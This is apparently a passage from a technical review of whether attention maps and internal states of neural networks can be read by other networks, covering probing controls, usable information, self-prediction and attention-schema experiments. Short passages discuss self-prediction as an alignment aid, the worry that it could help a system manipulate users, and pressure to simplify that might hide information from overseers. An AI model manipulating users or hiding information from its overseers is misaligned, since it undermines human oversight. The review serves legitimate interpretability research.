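In the Princeton test, the pattern of zeros has the role that position has there. The corresponding control is to shuffle only the nonzero weights, so that real and false maps have identical zeros. Tests where a language model describes another model's activations in words also need such controls, because a plausible description may come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the activations.

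### How much training the judgement takes

Accuracy after 800 passes through the training maps doesn't show how easily a receiver learned the task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning as well as the result. They imagine two people who have the same list of inputs. Only one has the labels, and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the inputs predict the labels well, the message can be short, but its length also includes the bits needed to convey the predictive rule.

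Their online version of the code pays for the rule indirectly. The labels go out in blocks. The first block costs the full price because nobody has learned anything yet. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. A probe that learns quickly produces a short code.

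Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment and found that accuracy could be misleading. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 93.7% with real tags and 96.3% with random ones, which made the meaningless task look easier. Description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten settings of the probe on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A variant of the method that removes unneeded units during training left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still uses the approach.

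An invented example shows what the measure would add for the Princeton maps. Sending 1,314 labels without any prediction takes 1,314 bits. Suppose two receivers both reach 80% accuracy and are then always 80% confident, so each label takes an average of 0.72 bits. One reaches this level after 100 maps and needs about 976 bits in all. The other reaches it after 1,000 maps and needs about 1,227. The first receiver found a much more obvious regularity, which the final accuracy alone would not show.

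Measuring description length would usefully add to the comparison of schema and control receivers. If practice in predicting its own attention prepares a network to judge the attention of others, a schema receiver should need fewer maps to learn. The measure is less helpful for the sender effect, because a watermark of zeros and a general regularity in how schema senders distribute attention would both produce a very short code.

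### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another long-standing control replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained BiLSTM on ELMo's basic word vectors. A linear probe on its output still reached 96.3% accuracy for parts of speech, within a point of both trained ELMo layers. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov found a similar result after replacing all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random matrices. In a second set of part-of-speech probes, accuracy on the first layer above the words fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Random layers mix each word with its neighbours, and that alone gives a probe a lot of useful information.

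A baseline with untrained senders would help interpret the Princeton result. In an untrained schema sender, the scores for keeping and removing a weight would probably be about equal, so the activator and suppressor would each act much like a coin toss. About a quarter of the weights would survive, in a new random pattern for every picture, and shuffling would make little difference that a receiver could detect. If receivers still recognised the real maps of such senders, the sender's design would be enough to make the maps recognisable, and training would not be needed to explain the recognition.

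An untrained receiver would keep its random layers frozen and learn only in its final block. Random layers often preserve enough of an input for a trained final block to classify it, so the important comparison is between an untrained schema receiver and an untrained control receiver. Farrell and colleagues propose that schema receivers do better because they have learned to model their own attention. An untrained schema receiver has the same parts but has not learned to do this. If it had the same advantage of about ten points over the untrained control, the proposal would be wrong, and the recurrent module or the mask would be the more likely cause.

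### Weak receivers and usable information

Ordinary maps may contain much more information that distinguishes them from scrambled ones than a score of 52.78% suggests, because a network may be unable to use that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains this distinction, with encryption as its main example. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original in the sense of Claude Shannon's classical theory, because unlimited computing power could recover the original, but the message is useless to a reader without that power.

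Their definition therefore includes the reader. Let V be the set of predictors that a receiver can become through training, X the map and Y its label. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it gets the map, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without the map. Usable information is the difference:

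I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

With equal numbers of real and scrambled maps, the first term is 1 bit. If a receiver's confidence always equalled its accuracy, the 80.87% accuracy of schema receivers with schema senders would correspond to about 0.30 bits per map, and the 70.61% accuracy of control receivers with schema senders to 0.13 bits. With control senders, the figures fall to 0.006 bits for schema receivers and 0.002 for control receivers. These conversions are rough because they treat an average over 27 receivers as a single receiver's accuracy.

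For some shuffles, ordinary maps can be shown to contain much more than 0.002 bits. A head computes all its scores from queries and keys with d entries each. If d is 64, every row of the 257 × 257 table of scores is a weighted sum of the same 64 basic rows. The logarithm of each attention weight is its score minus a constant for its row, so the table of logarithms needs at most 65 basic rows. Shuffling each row separately would almost always destroy this property, so a standard calculation could identify the real map without any training. The calculation would fail if every row were shuffled the same way, because that reorders the keys without changing the number of basic rows.

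The Princeton receivers could not easily have learned such a calculation from the output of their frozen layers. They may not even have detected much of a picture in an ordinary map, because the average weight in a row of 257 is about 0.004. Unless the researchers rescaled the maps, which they do not mention, many of them would be almost black. Darkness cannot by itself explain the difference between senders, since a mask only removes weight, but it is one reason not to assume that a map with a low score contains no information.

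Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging the set of predictors cannot raise the lowest achievable surprise. With a balanced test, a receiver with all its layers trainable therefore has access to at least as much usable information as a frozen one of the same design. It might still score lower in practice, because complex predictors overfit when examples are few, and 1,314 maps are few for training a whole vision transformer.

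Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the same framework to comparisons between networks. They show that two representations may look different to a rigid observer and identical to a more flexible one. This could explain the sender effect if schema senders and control senders produce maps with equally clear signs of being real, but frozen layers can pick up only the signs in masked maps. Farrell and colleagues write that an attention schema "made the network more interpretable to other networks". Their experiment supports this for vision transformers with frozen layers, but it may not hold for other receivers.

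Usable information also offers a direct test of the sparsity objection. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the framework to find flaws in datasets, describes a conditional version that sets aside a known attribute W:

I_V(X → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | X, W)

Here W could be the positions of the zeros, or the column sums. A result near zero would mean that the rest of the map adds nothing a receiver can use. Researchers could also study single maps with the pointwise version used in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which compares the probability a predictor gives to the right answer with and without the input. A receiver that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 gains 0.85 bits over a 50/50 guess, and one that gives it 0.2 loses 1.3 bits. If the gains were largest for the sparsest maps, the zeros would be a likely cause.

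### How firm the numbers are

Each receiver's score comes from 146 test maps. For a receiver that guesses, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 146), or about 4.1 percentage points, so a single score of 57% would be weak evidence that a receiver does better than chance. The average of 27 such scores would have a standard error of only 0.8 points if they were independent.

When neither network had a schema, the reported standard error was 1.21 points, which implies that the 27 individual scores had a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. Guessing alone would produce a spread that large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Some receivers therefore probably learned something about ordinary maps, and others may have scored below chance, as they would if they had recognised the counterparts of test maps. A list of the 27 scores would be more informative than their average.

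The analysis of variance treated all 108 scores as independent. The effect sizes confirm this, since the published 0.57 for the sender effect comes from 136.18 / (136.18 + 104), where 104 is the 108 scores minus the four combinations.

The three scores from one repetition may not have been independent, since they could resemble one another if they shared senders or settings. In the worst case, they would be perfectly correlated, leaving only nine independent results in each combination and reducing all the F values to a third of their size. The sender effect would still be very strong, with an F of about 45. The receiver effect would fall to 3.4, with a p-value of roughly 0.075, and the interaction to 1.7, with a p-value of about 0.2. The interaction is the most fragile of the three, because a correlation of only about 0.15 within repetitions would raise its p-value above the usual 5% threshold.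 However, if the same senders supplied maps to both kinds of receiver, comparing the receivers within each sender would remove some of the noise and might make the receiver effect clearer.

### The missing controls

Six further experiments would narrow down the explanation. Each would measure how accurately a receiver distinguishes real maps from scrambled ones.

| Experiment | What high accuracy would mean | What accuracy near chance would mean |
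|---|---|---|
| Schema senders with a self-prediction weight of 0 | The mask or other added parts are enough to make maps easy to judge | The sender effect depends on self-prediction |
| Control senders' maps with masks of matched sparsity | Zeros can explain the sender effect | Zeros alone are not enough |
| A simple statistical classifier on schema senders' maps | A few sums reveal the false maps, and no model of attention is needed | Receivers used more complex structure |
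| An untrained receiver on schema senders' maps | Earlier training on photographs and self-prediction is unnecessary | Earlier training matters |
| A receiver trained from scratch on control senders' maps | Ordinary maps contain usable structure that frozen receivers missed | The structure is hard to learn from 1,314 maps, or hardly exists |
| A receiver of another architecture on schema senders' maps | The maps are easy to judge for more than one kind of network | The advantage depends on the match between sender and receiver |

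Setting the self-prediction weight to 0 tests the preferred explanation most directly. The network would keep all its parts, including the recurrent module and the mask, but would not be trained to predict its own attention. An intermediate accuracy, say 65%, would suggest that the mask and self-prediction both contribute. Researchers could then try several weights between 0 and 0.2 to see whether accuracy rises with the weight. Liu and colleagues have already built the opposite variant, which has self-prediction but no mask, though they tested it only on cooperative games. If receivers judged its maps as accurately as those of ordinary schema senders, the sparsity objection would fail.

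Matched masks should come in more than one form, because the arrangement of the zeros may matter more than their number. One set of control maps could have zeros in new random places for each picture, another could have them in the same places every time, and a third could have its smallest weights set to zero. If only the maps with fixed zeros were easy to judge, receivers would be recognising the fixed pattern of zeros. It would take even less work to record the schema senders' attention again just before the mask is applied, since this needs no new senders.

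The simple classifier could be a logistic regression, which weights a few numbers and adds them up. Its inputs would be the largest column sum, the sum of the diagonal, the total weight and the number of empty columns. If it also reached about 81%, there would be little reason to describe the receivers as modelling attention. A low score would be weaker evidence that they do model it, because the inputs might not include the right statistic.

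A receiver's 1,314 training maps and 146 test maps add up to the 1,460 that one sender yields, which suggests that each receiver trained and was tested on a single sender, and so had to judge new pictures but never a new network. To test whether the learning carries over to new networks, researchers could train a receiver on the maps of one schema sender and test it on those of another with different random starting weights. Since each sender learns its own mask, the receiver should fail if it relied on the positions of one sender's zeros and succeed if it learned something about schema senders in general.

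Every receiver at Princeton was a vision transformer first trained on the same small collection of photographs. Choosing another architecture for the receiver would take some care. A convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, would pick up diagonals and stripes but might miss a column sum that extends over the whole map. A network that treats the map as a list of connections between tokens could add up columns easily.

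## Whether learning to predict itself makes a network easier to read

Farrell and colleagues attribute the large sender effect at Princeton to self-prediction, which they think makes a schema network's attention more regular. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, had already tested a more general form of the idea on networks with no attention mechanism. Ziman and Graziano belonged to both teams. AE Studio, the company that employs the rest of Premakumar's team, helped fund both studies.

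When a network learns to predict its own internal states, training changes both the predictions and the states, because both depend on the network's weights. In most other prediction tasks, the target is fixed. The error in self-prediction can therefore fall either because the predictions improve or because the states become simpler. If simpler states are also easier for an outside receiver to decode, self-prediction should make a network easier to read. Premakumar and colleagues tested whether self-prediction simplifies a network, but not whether that helps a receiver.

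### How Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity

They gave ordinary classifiers extra outputs in the last layer, one for each activation (the number a unit passes on) in a chosen target layer. The training loss was

L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · (â − a)²

where L_c is the classification loss, a is the list of n activations in the target layer, and â is the network's prediction of them. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each part counts. The team trained each version ten times and compared it with a baseline that had no self-prediction.

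| Task | Network | What it predicted | Self-prediction weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | Perceptron with one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10: small photographs in ten categories | ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with an added hidden layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDB: favourable or unfavourable film reviews | Word vectors followed by a hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100, 500 |

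The first measure of complexity was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. The researchers removed the extra outputs before calculating it, to compare networks of the same shape. If many weights are close to zero, the network practically ignores many of its inputs and uses fewer parameters. However, the measure depends on scale. In a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling the hidden activations and halving the final weights leaves every output the same but halves the standard deviation.

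The second measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), has a firmer basis in theory. It describes how quickly the region of low-loss weight settings around a trained network shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum. If the loss may exceed the minimum by up to ε, the size of this region is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. For a network with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's width only tenfold. A low RLCT therefore means that many changes to the weights would raise the loss only slightly.

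Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for most real networks, so the team estimated it by sampling. The procedure starts at the trained weights and takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards the start. The standard estimate is then

λ̂ = (N / log N) · (average loss during sampling − loss at the start)

where N is the number of training examples. The result depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, which the researchers chose partly by looking at the loss curves. A diagnostic of the sampling, which they had expected to be close to 1, came out fairly low. They suspect that this was because they kept the step size constant. The ranking of networks on the same task is probably more reliable than the individual values.

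### What self-prediction changed

The RLCT was lower with self-prediction in all three tasks and generally fell further as the self-prediction weight increased. The final weights also had a narrower distribution in every task, although on CIFAR-10 it did not narrow steadily as the self-prediction weight increased. In a summary on AE Studio's website, Premakumar and colleagues write that complexity measures "decrease proportionally" as the self-prediction weight increases, which overstates the CIFAR-10 result.

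The exceptions were MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden units and a self-prediction weight of 20 or 50. These networks largely failed to learn the digits, and their RLCT estimates were anomalous. The other MNIST networks stayed close to the baseline's accuracy of nearly 100%. Self-prediction did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it improved it slightly on IMDB, especially at the higher weight.

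These experiments had no receiver. The paper measures complexity, and only proposes in its discussion that such networks should be easier for others to predict. The closest thing to a receiver is each network's own final layer, which works much like a linear probe for the category. That layer's accuracy did not rise on two of the three tasks, so there is little sign that the category became easier to decode.

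It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to the Princeton schema networks. The ratio of self-prediction weight to classification weight in their training was only about 0.053. If Premakumar and colleagues kept the classification weight at 1, the smallest ratio they tested was 0.5, almost ten times higher. The two losses have different targets and scales, so the ratios can't be compared exactly, but the pressure on the Princeton networks to simplify may have been quite weak.

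### The alignment argument and its critics

Members of the team also argued in *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that self-prediction could help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In their view, networks that model themselves should be easier for other AI systems and human overseers to predict, which would help them cooperate. Simpler networks might also be easier to interpret. Researchers can apply the method without first understanding a network's internals, and it seemed to reduce performance only slightly. The team was concerned that self-prediction might make a capable system better at manipulating its users and, because it draws on a theory of consciousness, could raise questions about the system's moral status. They also did not know whether results from small classifiers would hold for larger models.

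One commenter doubted that the networks were modelling themselves. A network could predict zero for every activation, and training could then make the activations small. The self-prediction loss would reduce to |a|², the penalty used in a known technique called activation regularisation. The commenter suggested training networks with this penalty to see whether their complexity fell as much. The team agreed that the two losses were similar and said they would make the comparison. They also argued that self-prediction does more than shrink activations, because its effect depends on how the activations vary together.

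Another exchange concerned an even simpler solution, which is to copy the activations. In the MNIST networks, the layer that makes the predictions receives the activations it has to predict as input, so it could bring the error to zero by copying them, without simplifying anything. Its weight matrix W would then be the identity matrix I. The team reported that W − I does not approach zero during training, and explained this by saying that training finds local optima rather than the global one.

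This explanation is incomplete. If the activations are held fixed, the squared error has no local minimum worse than the global one. The gradient given in the post, 2Eaaᵀ, suggests another reason. If a hidden unit is always zero, the gradient for the weights that multiply its activation is also zero, so training never corrects them. W can therefore differ from the identity while the network copies every active unit perfectly. The self-prediction error would help settle the question, but the paper reports only classification accuracy.

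The gradient also suggests that simplification might occur early in training. Weights usually start out small, so the first predictions are close to zero and the loss is close to |a|², as the first commenter described. This pushes the network toward smaller activations, but the pressure disappears as the layer learns to copy. Even if activations do shrink, the effect on measured complexity is hard to predict. The final layer needs larger weights to produce equally confident answers from smaller activations, but its weights also grow more slowly in training when its inputs are small.

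A third commenter argued that the networks had far more capacity than such easy tasks require. Self-prediction might have reduced overfitting by using up the excess, but a network working on a hard problem might have little capacity to spare. The smallest MNIST networks failed when self-prediction was weighted heavily, which is consistent with this explanation.

A further control would separate the effect of self-prediction from that of a general pressure towards uniform activations. Researchers could train a network to predict the activations it produces for a different, randomly chosen picture. The network could then reduce its error only by predicting averages and making its activations less variable. If its complexity fell as much as with ordinary self-prediction, predicting its current activations would not be the cause.

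### Two networks colour a picture

In their third experiment, Farrell and colleagues put two networks to work on the same picture, which they compare to two children sharing a page in a colouring book. On each turn, both networks chose pixels to colour. They could see which pixels each had coloured before, but not what the other was about to choose. The pictures came from a pool of 2,000, and the networks learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it earns. Both networks received the same reward:

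R = 0.5 · n_new / (1 + 1.7 · n_overlap)

Here n_new is the number of pixels newly coloured on that turn and n_overlap is the number that both networks chose. A hundred new pixels earn 50 points if there is no overlap, 18.5 if one pixel overlaps, and 2.8 if ten do. The first few overlapping pixels reduce the score far more than later ones.

The researchers trained each type of team for 50 epochs of 6,000 turns and repeated this 15 times. The table gives averages over all epochs.

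| Team | Mean reward | Mean overlap (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Two schema networks | 2.04 | 54.51 |
| One schema network and one control network | 1.91 | 54.89 |
| Two control networks | 1.76 | 57.79 |

Teams of two schema networks earned 16% more reward than teams of two control networks and had 5.7% less overlap. If overlap had fallen by the same percentage on every turn and nothing else had changed, the formula would give a reward increase of at most 6%. The rest must have come from colouring more new pixels or from a different distribution of overlap, such as more turns with none. Mixed teams had almost as little overlap as teams of two schema networks, but only about half their reward advantage over teams of two control networks.

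In the mixed teams, the schema network soon chose fewer pixels and continued to choose few, while the control network chose more and more from about epoch 10. Farrell and colleagues infer that the control network had learned to predict its partner and could safely colour large areas, while the schema network could not predict the control network as well and so limited its own choices. On this interpretation, a schema again helps mainly by making a network more predictable to others.

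A division of labour would produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 pixels are still blank and both networks choose at random, without predicting anything. If each chooses 100, they will overlap on 10 pixels on average, and a turn with exactly that overlap earns about 5.3 points. If one chooses 180 and the other 20, the average overlap is 3.6 pixels, which corresponds to about 13.8 points. Both teams choose 200 pixels in total, but the unequal team earns more than twice as much. If one network does all the colouring, there is no overlap.

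In teams of two similar networks, the members chose similar numbers of pixels on average, but they may still have divided the work unequally within each run. If the first network did most of the colouring in half the runs and the second did most of it in the other half, their averages would be about equal. In a mixed team, the schema network may have a small initial tendency to choose fewer pixels, perhaps because of its sparser attention or its additional training loss, and this could give it the minor role in most runs. The results of individual runs would show whether this happened.

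A better test is to compare the overlap with the amount expected by chance. If one network chooses 180 of 1,000 blank pixels and the other chooses 20, they would overlap on 3.6 pixels on average by chance, so an overlap of 3.6 would be no evidence of prediction, but an overlap of 1 would show that the networks were avoiding each other. Because the partners trained together for 300,000 turns, they could still have learned a fixed arrangement in which one colours the left side and the other the right. To check, researchers could replace the schema network with one from another team. The control network should still avoid most of the overlap if a schema makes networks predictable in general, but the advantage should largely disappear if the partners had only learned a private arrangement.

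Neither network ever received its partner's attention maps. The game therefore tests how the networks coordinate their behaviour, and it relates only indirectly to reading another network's internals.

### Other cooperative games and later schemas

Liu and colleagues had already tested their schema agents in two cooperative games. In the ghost game, each agent's reward fell by one point for every step, and fell further the more ghosts the team could see. In the other game, two agents shared a reward for cleaning a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The schema agents did marginally better in both games, but Premakumar and colleagues cite this work as showing that a schema "greatly improves performance" when agents must cooperate. Liu and colleagues leave to future work whether the schema can represent and predict other agents' attention. It may simply have helped each agent control its own attention,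 and single-agent versions of the games would help check this.

Saxena and colleagues introduced an attention module in 2025 that improved vision transformers by widely varying amounts. When networks were trained on two tasks that used the same pictures of dot clusters, the best version of the module raised accuracy from 78.66% to 96.71%. On a set of eye-disease tasks, the best version made almost no difference (83.46% compared with 83.44%). The researchers also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture to cause errors. The module made networks more resistant to one type of attack, but results for another type were mixed. All of these tests measure a network's performance on its own task.

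Their analysis of the module's codebook of attention patterns is more relevant to legibility. When a network had to classify both everyday objects and house numbers, it used the codebook entries in significantly different proportions for the two (p = 0.0052). The proportions did not differ significantly between any two of the eye-disease tasks, which used similar images. A receiver given only the entries a network used might be able to tell whether the image showed an object or a house number, but probably not which disease the network was being used to detect.

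*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) studies a different kind of self-knowledge. The system disables or replaces its own components, records how its performance changes, and trains a model to predict the effects of changes it has not tried. In an artificial system of 24 components, testing 56 pairs instead of 4 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each intervention was matched with the wrong consequence, the error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for correctly matched records. The model had therefore learned about particular components and not just the typical size of an effect.

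Using this model to choose changes reduced regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, by 31.7% compared with choosing without it. The model was not significantly better than a simpler method that relied directly on recorded effects. The system was good at recognising redundant components, which can replace each other, but not components that work only in combination. Tomaszewski cites a 2026 journal version of Premakumar and colleagues' paper for the narrower claim that self-prediction reduces complexity and increases regularity. Neither study tests whether another network can use the result.

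Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues go further in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a position paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They write that Premakumar and colleagues demonstrated "prosocial autocatalysis" in models with an attention schema, which became better at predicting others and more predictable to them. The original paper doesn't show this, because its networks had no attention schema and never interacted with or predicted another network. Normandale and colleagues also say that cooperation emerged without being explicitly programmed. But in the colouring game, which they also cite, both networks received a shared reward with a penalty for overlap, so training directly encouraged cooperation.

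### Why simpler states can be harder to read

Suppose a hidden unit has an average value of 0 for golf balls and 4 for garbage trucks, with random variation around each average that has a standard deviation of 1. If half the pictures show each object, a network that always predicts 2 for this unit has a mean squared error of 5. A receiver that answers "truck" whenever the value is above 2 is right 97.7% of the time. Training could reduce the self-prediction error in several ways:

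| Change to the unit | Self-prediction error | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 97.7% |
| All values, including the variation, halve | 1.25 | 97.7% |
| The random variation disappears | 4 | 100% |
| The two averages move to 1 and 3 | 2 | 84.1% |

Every change makes the unit more predictable, but only the one that helps self-prediction least makes it easier to read. Moving the averages closer together makes it harder to read. The classification loss offers some protection, because it penalises changes that stop the network from distinguishing golf balls from trucks. Information the task does not require, such as whether the background is grass or road, has no similar protection, so a network under pressure to simplify might lose it first. Receivers could then decode the network's answer as easily as before but find it harder to learn anything else, which would be a disadvantage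 for overseers who want to know more than the answer.

The same problem arises with attention maps. If every token spread its attention evenly over all the others, a network could predict its own attention perfectly. But shuffling such a map would not change it, so no receiver could tell real maps from scrambled ones. The high scores for schema senders at Princeton therefore show that their maps had not become uniform. The maps may still have collapsed into an uneven pattern that was the same for every picture, as a mask with fixed zeros might produce. A receiver trained to name a picture's category from such maps would fail, because they would contain no information about the picture.

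## Recovering content and answers from attention maps alone

To name a picture's category from an attention map, a receiver has to get some information about the picture from the map. Judging whether a map is real or scrambled does not require this. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a receiver to name categories in *Evolving Attention with Residual Convolutions* (2021), three years before the Princeton test, and two studies from 2019 tried comparable things with text. In each case, the receiver may have recovered only the input, which is the picture or text the sender was given, and not the computation, which is what the sender did with that input. Recovering the computation would include finding out which answer the sender reached or whether that answer was wrong.

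### A picture's category from one row of a map

Wang and colleagues compared two image classifiers that combine convolutional layers with attention. In the standard one, each layer computes its maps independently. The other uses "evolving attention", in which each layer also builds on the maps of the layer before it. Let S_i be the scores that layer i computes from its own queries and keys, and L_i the scores that it finally passes to softmax. In the version they analysed,

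L_i = CNN(0.5 · L_{i−1} + 0.5 · S_i)

where CNN is a convolutional layer that combines each score with neighbouring scores and with those of other heads.

In the middle of these networks, each picture is a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. For each of the eight heads, the researchers took the centre token's row of attention weights and reshaped it into a heatmap. They then used a separate 12-layer DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, to predict the photograph's category from these 1,568 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

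| Sender | Receiver's accuracy, layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Sender's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 24.50% | 31.18% | 17.55% | 74.33% |
| Evolving attention | 31.02% | 31.71% | 31.93% | 75.23% |

Even one row of a map therefore contains a lot of information about the category. Wang and colleagues conclude that evolving attention produces better maps, although at layer 18 the receiver's accuracy rose by 14 points and the sender's own accuracy by less than one. Maps can evidently become much easier to decode without making the sender much better at its task. The three layers may have similar scores because half of the input to each convolution comes from the previous layer, so layer 18 could keep much of the information in layer 17's map even if its own queries and keys added nothing.

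The heatmaps probably show the rough outlines of objects. For a fixed query, a token's score depends on its key and its position, and tokens with similar vectors have similar keys. Patches of sky therefore tend to get similar weights, as do patches of a bird, and the boundary between them appears in the heatmap. Even an untrained head would produce outlines to some extent, and training can make them much sharper. *A Contrastive Learning Foundation Model Based on Perfectly Aligned Sample Pairs* (2025) reports that the attention maps of a network for aerial and satellite images sometimes trace objects about as precisely as methods designed to outline them.

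An obvious control would be to give the DenseNet the photograph, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, instead of the map. If it named about 31% of the categories from these thumbnails, there would be little reason to think that the maps provided more than the object's rough appearance. Wang and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with maps from an untrained sender.

### Grammar from the maps of a language model

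Sentences have grammatical structure, which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tried to recover from the 144 attention heads of BERT. In the type of analysis they used, almost every word depends on another word, its governor. In "the dog barked loudly", "the" depends on "dog", while "dog" and "loudly" depend on "barked". Their probe estimates the probability that word i governs word j:

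p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [wₖ αₖ(i, j) + uₖ αₖ(j, i)] )

Here αₖ(i, j) is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k. The probe learns only two numbers per head, wₖ and uₖ, or 288 in all, so it can memorise very little. In a second version, these numbers depend on the two words, which the probe gets as GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors. The probe can then rely on one head for an article and its noun and on another for a verb and its object.

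| What the receiver gets | Governors found |
|---|---|
| Maps and word vectors | 77% |
| Maps only | 61% |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words, no maps | 58% |
| Word vectors and maps from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30% |
| Nothing (it always picks the next word to the right) | 26% |

The 58% comes from a small network given two words and the distance between them, but no maps. Maps alone score only three points higher, but maps and word vectors together score 19 points higher, so the maps clearly add information beyond the two words and their distance. However, this is a weak baseline because it uses only two words at a time, whereas BERT computed its maps from the whole sentence. A network given the whole sentence but no maps would be a fairer comparison and would probably score much higher than 58%.

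The 30% is harder to interpret. In the second version of the probe, the word vectors only determine how much each attention weight counts, so when the maps are useless, the words cannot help either. The 47-point gap between the trained and the mostly random BERT therefore shows that the probe depended on trained maps, but not how much those maps add to what the words already reveal.

Clark and colleagues also tested individual heads without training a probe, taking the word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess. One head found the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed-distance rule scored 70.2%, so that head may have done little more than attend to the next word.

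Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, have since recovered grammar from a single map, the average of all the maps that a language model computes for a text across heads and layers. They trained a parser on this average without giving it any words. With BERT as the sender, the parser found 81.3% of the governors, compared with 61% for Clark and colleagues' probe, which used 144 separate maps. The studies used different texts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the newer parser is a small transformer that combines information along rows and columns, so it can use patterns that a weighted sum of attention weights misses.

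Part of its score may need no information about the particular sentence. Liang and colleagues also trained the parser on attention rollout, an older way of combining layers. For a model with two layers, rollout is

(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

where A₁ and A₂ are the layers' average maps and the identity matrix I represents the path that bypasses attention. (The averaged map uses only the terms A₁ and A₂.) In deep models, rollout concentrates nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens and looks much the same for every text. Even so, the parser found 46.2% of governors from BERT's rollout and between 44% and 54% from those of three newer models. Position and sentence length could account for a good deal of this, and a parser that gets nothing else would show how much.

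### Borrowed attention weights as a guide

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, gave attention weights to a receiver that already had the text. They were replying to Jain and Wallace, who had found that very different weights could leave a network's predictions almost unchanged. The sender was a BiLSTM with an attention layer, which produces one row of weights per text. The receiver was a simple network that processed each word without access to its neighbours, then combined the results using weights the researchers had fixed in advance. They compared this receiver with a version that learned its own weights.

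Because a BiLSTM mixes context into the vector at every position, a weight on "the" may work well if that vector also reflects "brilliant" two words later. In the simple network, a weight on "the" emphasises only "the", so borrowed weights can help only if they fall on words that are informative by themselves.

The adversarial weights came from a second BiLSTM, which the researchers trained with the loss

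L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD measures how much the predictions ŷ of the two networks differ, and KL measures how much their attention weights α differ. Training therefore rewarded the second network for matching the first network's predictions while using different attention weights. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The last row is calculated from the class sizes.

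| Weights | Diabetes (hospital notes) | Anaemia (hospital notes) | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Borrowed from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| None (every answer is "positive") | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

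Borrowed weights did better than the simple network's own on all four tasks. The gain was large only for diabetes. On film-review sentences it was 0.007, which is probably too small to be meaningful with 1,725 test sentences.

The adversarial weights lose far more of their usefulness outside the network that produced them. In their own BiLSTM, they gave F1 scores of 0.815 on film-review sentences and 0.905 on full reviews. In the simple network, they did worse than uniform weights on both tasks, and worse than calling everything positive on the sentences. Anaemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to notes in which a few words determine the diagnosis. This makes good weights hard to replace, and the adversarial weights there stayed closer to the original ones.

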